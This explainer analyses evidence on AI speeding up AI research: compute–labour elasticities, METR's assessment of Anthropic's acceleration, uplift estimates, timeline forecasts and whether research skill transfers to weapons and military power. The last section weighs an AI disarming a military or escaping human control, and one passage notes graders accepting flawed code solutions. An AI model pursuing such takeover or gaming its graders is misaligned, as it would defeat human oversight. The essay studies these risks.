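If a company keeps the same chips and gets ten times as much labour, its research output rises by a factor of 10^0.5, or about 3.2. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes:

Output = 1 / (0.5/compute + 0.5/labour)

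If both inputs start at 1 and labour rises to 10, output rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8. The first term stays at 0.5 however much labour the company adds, so output can never more than double. The same method gives the other figures in this table.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times | A million times | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |
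| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |

An elasticity below 1 always puts a limit on the speed-up, but the limit may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) works through the case in the third row, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. Even a year at that pace would bring enormous change.

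Even an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing power. In a Cobb-Douglas function, labour's exponent is then one-third, so if the supply of chips is fixed, r falls to a third of its previous value. All their estimates of r then fall below 1. For language models, the estimate based on papers falls from about 1.9 to 0.6.

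Davidson and Houlden also use a Cobb-Douglas function, and their two adjustments for fixed hardware cut r by more than half. Their final estimate of r is still above 1 because they had already nearly tripled it to account for improvements in what AI can do. Much of the disagreement about r is therefore about how much more useful it is to have smarter AI researchers than to have more of them.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

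Parker Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If companies responded by buying a lot more computing power per employee, that would suggest that the two are good substitutes.

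This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, so extra researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips. Replacing total computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models lowered the elasticity to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

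The results differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, but the largest models need 100 times as many calculations. An experiment at a hundredth of the size of the largest model then costs ten times as much as before. In Whitfill and Wu's data, the price of such experiments rose faster than wages, but companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which is what we would expect if nothing else could replace them.

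It isn't clear which measure is right. Taking account of the size of the largest models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if total computing power were the right measure. But the data on total computing power are better. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

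The one-third figure came from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A different ratio wouldn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but estimates for a single year differ so much that it is hard to be confident it did.

The sample also has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as similar, but only an estimate below 1 implies a limit on output. With equal weights, that limit would be more than 300 times the original output, so it might not matter for a long time.

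### What the history of AI suggests

A commenter on Davidson's post argued that the history of AI rules out a low elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour. The computing power available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, the shortage of labour should by now be a hard limit on progress. Adding researchers would then speed up progress enormously, the opposite of what we would expect under the compute objection.

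Davidson found this convincing against the simple version of the objection, but less convincing if large experiments are the scarce input. Companies have increased the size of their biggest training runs at least as fast as they have added chips, so the number of large experiments they can run may have fallen a little.

His post gives another argument against that version. If large experiments limited progress, progress should have slowed over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. A commenter replied that a company that spends $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can increase its budget for experiments by the same factor. It could then run as many experiments as before at a thousandth of the size of its largest model.

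The commenter who had pointed to the growth in computing power also offered a thought experiment, which Davidson thought was probably the strongest argument against the version of the objection based on large experiments. A company with OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's typical one, would surely make much slower progress. It would then be a strange coincidence if making researchers faster and better stopped helping at exactly the level OpenAI has now. The argument is good against a very low limit, such as twice the present pace, but it doesn't show whether the limit is 10 times or 1,000 times the present pace.

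There is also evidence that large experiments are hard to replace. Henry Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the discoveries that most improve large models also take the most computing power to find and confirm. This supports Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate, at least for the discoveries that have mattered most so far.

### The estimates from 2026

More recently, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used an r of exactly 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been roughly tripling each year. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings on the elasticity inconclusive and cite no newer estimate.

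They also ask whether the feedback loop already sustains itself while people still do part of the research. They measure AI's ability with an index that combines many tests, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than 4.7. By their calculation, progress would accelerate by itself if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the recent figure at 9%, based on a survey of Anthropic staff that probably exaggerated the benefit.

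On these numbers, the loop would have to be at least 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. That is a smaller gap than Naam's estimate of 5 to 10 times, and Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to another assumption in the usual model, that a large number of weak researchers can always replace a strong one. This would imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo the best AI researcher in the world. He therefore separates progress in making AI cheaper to run on the research tasks it can already do from progress in making it able to do more of them. An intelligence explosion requires both to happen fast enough.

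Tadepalli's estimate of r for efficiency is 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. The matching figure for capability is 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to hold AI back. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the data are too weak for that and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. He also assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks, taken from an earlier model.

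His efficiency figure compares AI efficiency, which multiplied by about 2.5 each year, with research staff, which multiplied by about 2.4. An error of less than 10% in either number could change the answer, and the available measurements of efficiency differ by far more than that. The fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test implies an r of about 1.4. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older AI designs with and without particular innovations and found that most of the gains since 2012 appeared only in very large models. The gains that would help at any size imply an r of about 0.1.

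That low figure may be too pessimistic. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for ideas that work in large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for other kinds of improvement, though nobody knows how many they would find.

### How to measure r and the elasticity

Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his conditions for an explosion hold, more than all his other inputs together. AI companies could measure this rate by recording each year how much computing power models of several sizes need to reach the same performance. Only gains that appear at every size could continue with a fixed supply of chips.

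Outsiders also need to know how fast research effort is growing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend running AI on their own research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so counting only human staff may now badly underestimate research effort.

The most direct test of r would be to give automated researchers a fixed set of chips and time each doubling of software efficiency. If each doubling took less time than the last, r would be above 1. The test would have to cover several doublings, because a few easy discoveries at the start could look like acceleration.

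Cunningham and colleagues suggest estimating the elasticity by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper version would use AI labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

Doubling the labour wouldn't reveal much, however. With equal shares, output would be 1.41 times as high if the elasticity were 1 and 1.33 times as high if it were 0.5, and a noisy experiment could easily miss that difference. With a hundred times the labour, output would be 10 times as high if the elasticity were 1 but only about twice as high if it were 0.5. A company couldn't hire a hundred times as many researchers for a test, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents once they can do the whole job. It would then have to check whether their discoveries still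 worked in its largest models, and Ho and Whitfill point out that only a few organisations have enough chips to do that.

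## What measurements of AI-assisted research show

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data in autumn 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. The public evidence for the speed-up is fairly good, but the evidence for its cause is much weaker.

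### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to a summary on the news blog Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

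*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR runs on donations and doesn't accept payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests of AI into a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose after that.

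| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The central estimate is that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old pace. At the low end of the range in the third row, its progress hardly sped up. METR's overall estimate was a twofold speedup on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

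METR gave two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models, or the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the apparent speed-up isn't real.

Much also depends on the models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that the public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic built its larger Mythos model, with no lasting change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace fitted the scores quite well. That would still be a large acceleration, but smaller than METR's headline figure.

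AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that progress clearly accelerated in 2024, around the time companies released the first reasoning models. It warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The same caution applies to METR's result, which covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's models are also close to the maximum score on many of the company's tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

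METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably helped start the speed-up in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't one of them. AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

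Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. That reason is believable, but the public still has to take METR's word for the 80%.

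Even METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing all of it would let others debate the question, but might not settle it.

### Why a factor of two mattered to Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company reaches it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

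In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version expressed less certainty and gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the speed-up could plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast.

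In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic and METR therefore broadly agreed about the size of the speed-up, but they used much of the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

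### From doubled progress to a labour uplift of ten

A twofold speed-up in overall progress could mean that AI makes researchers far more than twice as productive. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates this labour uplift at about tenfold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026), she reaches this estimate in three steps.

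**Software must account for the whole speedup.** METR found that training compute hadn't started growing faster, so software progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did. Suppose chips and software normally contribute one unit of progress each per year. If total progress doubles from two units to four while chips still contribute one, software has to contribute three. If software normally provides two-thirds of progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

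**Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.** Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares for labour and computing power, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. If computing power for experiments stays on its usual trend, making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

**Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner.** Companies normally offset this by adding people and chips. Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at roughly the old rate, so AI has to help more and more to keep progress at the new speed. Cotra thinks the uplift may be about tenfold after several months of this, but she calls the figure very uncertain.

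Cotra compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. It would speed up research more than having ten times as many researchers, who would get in one another's way.

The first two steps are easy to repeat with other starting points. The table is based on the assumptions that software normally provides half of progress, that labour and computing power have equal shares, and that AI caused the entire speed-up.

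| Overall progress compared with before | Software progress required | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by overall figures anywhere from the top row to the bottom one, so the uplift could be under 3 or as high as 25 even before the last step of Cotra's calculation. Her calculation is a good argument that the uplift is larger than the speed-up in overall progress, but it is much weaker evidence for the figure of ten.

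The assumption about how easily labour can substitute for computing power also matters. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double software progress. An elasticity that low would imply that Anthropic's speed-up was smaller than METR thinks, or that the company also gave its researchers a lot more computing power.

### Can researchers tell how much AI helps them?

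Anthropic's own staff put their uplift at about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate. But the staff's figure comes from informal polls on the workplace chat service Slack, in which people clicked an emoji to show how much the latest model had sped up their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

In a METR trial between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools. The forum user wunan cited this trial as a reason to doubt an earlier survey in which Anthropic's heaviest AI users reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x. Wunan also noted that the trial suggested people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

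The measured slowdown is out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes the results as an unreliable guide to AI's effect.

The main problem was that the developers chose which tasks to include, knowing that METR might forbid AI on any of them. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 (METR, 2026). Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most makes it look less useful than it is. METR thinks newer models probably speed developers up, but it no longer has a trial that can measure the speedup.

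METR has also criticised staff surveys when their results were reassuring. In February 2026 Anthropic used one to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little evidence for it, because the sample was small, the questions were crude and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Most of these problems also apply to an emoji poll.

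Karthik Tadepalli tested the high figures by working out what else they would imply. In his earlier explainer, he had used an uplift of 7, which is lower than the staff reported. If research output rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a company without AI would need 49 times as many researchers to match that uplift. Tadepalli calculates that Anthropic should sooner fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its computing power for experiments, than give up its best AI. He suspects that its researchers would disagree with both claims.

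OpenAI asked its staff a question of this kind for *Research acceleration* (November 2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the square-root assumption, a team that keeps 60% of its staff has about 77% of its effective labour, so the newer AI must provide an uplift of about 1.3 to compensate. The answer about computing power also gives about 1.3. That uplift would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

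These answers are probably better evidence than a poll, because a research team has some idea what it would lose with fewer chips. But they leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, they come from a different company, and they are still self-reports about a hypothetical trade. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, though not by much.

Anthropic's code output gives another estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021 to 2024. The company acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implies an uplift of more than 2 from coding agents alone, if the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and AI may well write more code than a person would for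 the same job.

Estimates of labour uplift range from 1.3 to 12, and the highest come from the least rigorous methods. An uplift well above 1 seems likely, but nobody outside Anthropic can show that it is near 10.

### The forecasts that followed

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues took METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up overall progress to 1.7 times its earlier rate. Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives roughly that number.

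Less than three months earlier, even the version of their own model that used Kokotajlo's more aggressive assumptions had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026 below 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed.

Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. When people at Anthropic suggested a fourfold uplift from Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called that very unlikely. It also explained why a true uplift of that size would greatly shorten its author's timelines.

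The AI Futures Project then used several methods to forecast when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | Forecast for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how it treats uncertainty |
| Continue the growth in staff's self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
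| Continue the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index, using staff self-reports | December 2027 |
| The same, assuming that AI did no meaningful research a year ago | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | Median of February 2027 |

Most of these dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods aren't independent. Nearly all rely on recent data from Anthropic, and two use its staff's self-reports. The date from Davidson's model assumes that a software explosion happens, which is one of the main points in dispute.

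The February 2027 date needs the most caution. The project got it by discarding every run in which AI had sped up research by a different amount. The model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability, so the remaining runs are unusual. In them, AI typically already has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The forecast moves later if the runs must also match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026.

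When a measurement is this surprising, the measurement might be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a large speed-up and 96% to a small one, and that METR was ten times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up was large. The forecaster should then raise the chance of a large speed-up from 4% to about 29%:

(0.04 × 10) / (0.04 × 10 + 0.96 × 1) = 0.29

The project could fairly reply that it never fully trusted its model and that METR had evidence the public hasn't seen. Lifland and colleagues also looked for mistakes in the model that could explain the surprise, but didn't reach a firm conclusion.

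After weighing all of this, the authors forecast that an SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

When the project graded *AI 2027* in early 2026, it found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on track. By November it said that AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Both findings can be right, because the first covered progress across the whole field in 2025 and the second is about AI's effect on research at one company. But the scenario looked too fast early in the year and too slow by autumn, which is a reason not to put too much weight on either verdict.

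### More computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power that Anthropic used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli thinks faster growth in computing power for experiments explains a large part of the speed-up.

If AI helps researchers come up with and code more ideas, an AI company gets more value from each extra chip used to test them. Tadepalli thinks it would be crazy for Anthropic not to give its researchers more chips if they became far more productive. He calculates that doubling the computing power for experiments, relative to its usual trend, would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before.

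In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to:

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If a company multiplies both inputs by the same amount, labour accounts for 55% of the resulting gain and computing power for 45%. Applying this split to the 80% that METR credits to AI gives 44% for AI's help with labour and 36% for extra computing power. METR allows the remaining 20% for other causes.

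Some of the staff interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written commentary on the argument, quotes one researcher as saying that people can "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said that ideas and computing power were now the only bottlenecks.

The weak point is that Tadepalli has no figures for what Anthropic did, and infers the extra chips from what a sensible company would do. His even split also assumes that each additional chip costs the same, but a company has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers. If the cost rises steeply, a company would add fewer chips and AI's share would be larger. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share reaches 80% only if the cost of another unit of computing power rises about 2.5 times with every doubling of computing power.

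The phrase "due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic gave its researchers more chips because AI had made them more productive, METR could reasonably count the whole gain as AI's, including the part that came from the extra chips. That is fine for explaining the past year. Separating out the effect of the chips matters more for predicting the next year, because a software intelligence explosion has to continue without added chips, and a company can't keep moving chips from other work into experiments indefinitely.

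The objection also weakens Cotra's estimate, which assumes that computing power for experiments stayed on trend. If labour and computing power contribute equally to software progress, tripling that progress takes nine times the labour when computing power is fixed, but only three times the labour when computing power also triples.

Evidence from companies other than Anthropic is less dramatic than METR's. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but the company thought overall progress probably wouldn't rise as quickly as those measures. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Tadepalli says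 Google DeepMind's results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. The difference may mean that Anthropic is ahead or that METR's estimate is too high.

### The figures that would settle the cause

The most useful redacted or missing number is how much computing power Anthropic spent on experiments each month since early 2024. Suppose software progress really has tripled, and use Cotra's equal shares. The required labour uplift then depends heavily on that number:

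| Computing power for experiments, compared with its usual trend | Labour uplift required |
|---|---|
| On trend | 9 |
| 2 times | 4.5 |
| 3 times | 3 |
| 9 times | None |

If the spending stayed close to trend, Tadepalli's explanation is wrong and most of the gain probably came from AI. If it rose to several times the trend, the people who doubled or tripled their estimate of how much AI helps researchers should lower it again.

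Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would test the speed-up itself. Such estimates don't have to depend on how close the newest models are to a perfect score. METR's doubling would be much easier to believe if the rate of algorithmic progress roughly tripled after October 2025, while the lower estimates would be more plausible if it rose by only about a third.

A company can go twice as fast while people still supply most of the important ideas, but a SAR has to supply them itself. It would therefore also help to know what AI contributes to each stage of building a model. AI help with writing experiment code is already widespread, and could level off once AI writes all the code. If AI has started to choose which experiments to run, and chooses them as well as good researchers do, the company is much closer to a SAR.

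Anthropic has commercial reasons to keep all of this from its competitors, but it could show the figures to a government without publishing them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report.

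## Whether skill at AI research becomes skill at everything else, and physical power

If an AI company automated all of its own research in 2027, it would have the best AI researcher in the world. To disarm a military, that AI or its successors would have to become good at very different work, such as designing weapons, running factories and planning operations. Unless the AI could win with software alone, someone would also have to build what it designed.

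### Why AI got good at mathematics first

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning. A company gives a model a problem, scores its answers, adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and repeats this many times. The method works best when a computer can do the scoring, because the model can practise almost without limit. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on an AI news site, gives the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing program that mastered chess in four hours of training. An AI might repeat a simulated task billions of times, but a general gets only one attempt at each war, and historians may still disagree fifty years later about why one side won.

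AI research is closer to chess than to war, because attempts can often be scored. In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 debate with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt describes how a company could train a model to do AI research. The company would ask the model to train a much smaller AI on eight chips, then score the result. It could set similar tasks for recognising images, generating video or playing games. Greenblatt thinks AI research is in some ways easier to learn than mathematics, because a researcher trying to make training twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, while a mathematician often can't tell how close they are to a proof. He expects the hardest part to be decisions about the largest experiments, because a company can afford only a few of them.

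The 2026 results in mathematics and theoretical computer science show how far AI can get on problems with definite answers. Patel worried in the debate that AI hadn't produced any new theory on the scale of group theory, the algebra of symmetry. Greenblatt replied that founding group theory was one of the greatest achievements in mathematics, and that AI was already producing small new ideas and steadily progressing to bigger ones. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem a few months later fits his prediction, though Ord's point about the lack of new fields still stands.

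These results are much weaker evidence about strategy, engineering or command. A proof stays correct whatever anybody does in response, and the mathematician can see the whole problem from the start. A strategist has to guess where the enemy's forces are, and the enemy will adapt once they see the plan. An engineer can test much of an engine's design on a computer, but has to run the engine to be sure it doesn't overheat. A commander relies on reports from people who may be frightened, mistaken or lying.

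Some military work can be checked quickly. An attacker either gets into a computer network or doesn't, and a computer can compare a million ways of routing supplies. The mathematics is good evidence that AI could soon surpass people at jobs like these.

### Practice that a data centre can't supply

Tadepalli left open whether the step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else depends on things outside AI companies. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

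Reed thinks AI gets good at whatever it has had the chance to practise, and that companies still add most abilities one at a time. Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each task to fix a single failure in a leading model. Reed sees no reason this work would become unnecessary once AI could do AI research.

For most jobs, AI also has very little to practise on, and even a system that can learn from fewer examples needs some. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company or win an election, but it contains few records of the steps people took. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is an exception, because the code people leave behind is the work itself.

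His military example is drone design. He doubts that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most. He accepts that AI could help people design drones faster, but is very sceptical that it could design a better one from start to finish without hearing from soldiers at the front or seeing its first prototypes crash.

A company could try to simulate what it can't observe, but it would struggle to tell whether its AI was improving at the real task or only at the simulation. This already happens in programming, where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding test. Reed also thinks some information doesn't exist until people react to one another. He spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds his plans useless within five minutes.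 An AI that had planned a war alone would have the same problem, at least at first.

### Learning on the job

Christiano thinks an AI could cross this gap. In the interview with Patel, he argued that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of competing with or controlling it. He expects superintelligence to be good at learning from experience in the real world, so it wouldn't need to practise everything beforehand.

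Tom Davidson develops this kind of argument further in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He accepts that trained networks transfer badly between fields. A network trained on chess, for example, is no good at Go. But the method used to train it can also train a network to play Go. Similarly, evolution gave people a way of learning that suited hunting on the savannah, and they now use it to study string theory. Davidson thinks an intelligence explosion would produce much better learning methods.

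An AI company would also have an advantage over evolution, because it could aim for methods that carry over to other tasks. Davidson suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing it on very different tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft, using specialist accounting software, working with old government computer systems and doing a few physical tasks. The company would keep whatever worked on all of them.

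An AI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need much data about each job. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience. Davidson is mainly unsure whether companies would share these recordings. He guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the intelligence explosion. In November he still thought that a gap between the lab and the real world wouldn't stop the explosion, according to the summary of Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026).

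Reed doubts that researchers could choose between learning methods without real problems to test them on, but Davidson's argument is stronger. If a method invented for coding also learned an unfamiliar game and a forty-year-old tax system quickly, it would be surprising if it failed at everything outside a computer.

His plan for collecting data works less well for war than for accounting, which thousands of people do every day. Navies rarely fight major battles, and armed forces keep much of what they know secret. But human commanders have the same problem, since hardly any living admiral has fought a fleet battle. An AI that had studied the same history and taken part in far more exercises might still be worse at war than at mathematics, but it would only have to be better than the people it was fighting.

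Greenblatt thinks an AI that was very good at designing chips, robots and factories could transform the world, and might not need to be good at politics or command. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and Maxim guns, in which case understanding Parliament wouldn't matter much.

Greenblatt's argument is a good answer if the attacker already has the Maxim guns. But designing them is hardware research, which needs physical feedback that Reed says a data centre lacks. Davidson and colleagues expect chip research to be harder to automate than software research for this reason, and because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice outside AI companies. The argument removes the need for political skill but leaves open how quickly AI could improve physical technology.

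### Cotra's yardstick

In February 2026, Cotra proposed measuring AI's effect on physical technology by how many years of progress, at the recent human pace, each calendar year would bring once AI did all the thinking.

People's answers differ enormously. The table gives rough numbers for the views Cotra describes in words and adds a view from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI would bring a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

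| View | Years of progress per calendar year |
|---|---|
| No takeoff | About 1, or modestly more |
| Slow takeoff | Rises over several years, starting before AI can do all the research |
| A century in a decade | At least 10 |
| Fast takeoff | Little change for some months, then hundreds or more |

At the top of this range, Cotra puts technologies such as molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light. At the bottom, AI lets the richest economies keep growing at 2% a year for a little longer, or perhaps grow at 2.5%.

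The case for a century of progress in a decade rests on how fast AI labour could grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. If current trends continued until AI was doing as much research as people, AI research effort would still be growing at least 25-fold a year. Progress would speed up most in fields that can advance through reasoning or simulation, and less in those that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Most weapons depend on both kinds of work. Guidance software can be improved through reasoning and simulation, but a new rocket fuel or submarine sensor needs physical experiments.

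### What thinking can't skip

Suppose engineers need twelve rounds of design and testing to get a new missile to work. Each round takes three weeks of thinking and three weeks of building and testing a prototype, so the project takes 72 weeks. If AI makes the thinking instantaneous, the project still takes 36 weeks. If AI also makes better guesses and needs only four rounds, the project takes 12 weeks.

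The disagreement about Cotra's yardstick is partly about how few rounds of building and testing a superintelligence would need. It might learn more from each test, or build twenty different prototypes at once. If it could simulate the missile perfectly, it might need only one round. Even then, someone would have to build the missile, so the project would still take at least three weeks unless building and testing also got faster.

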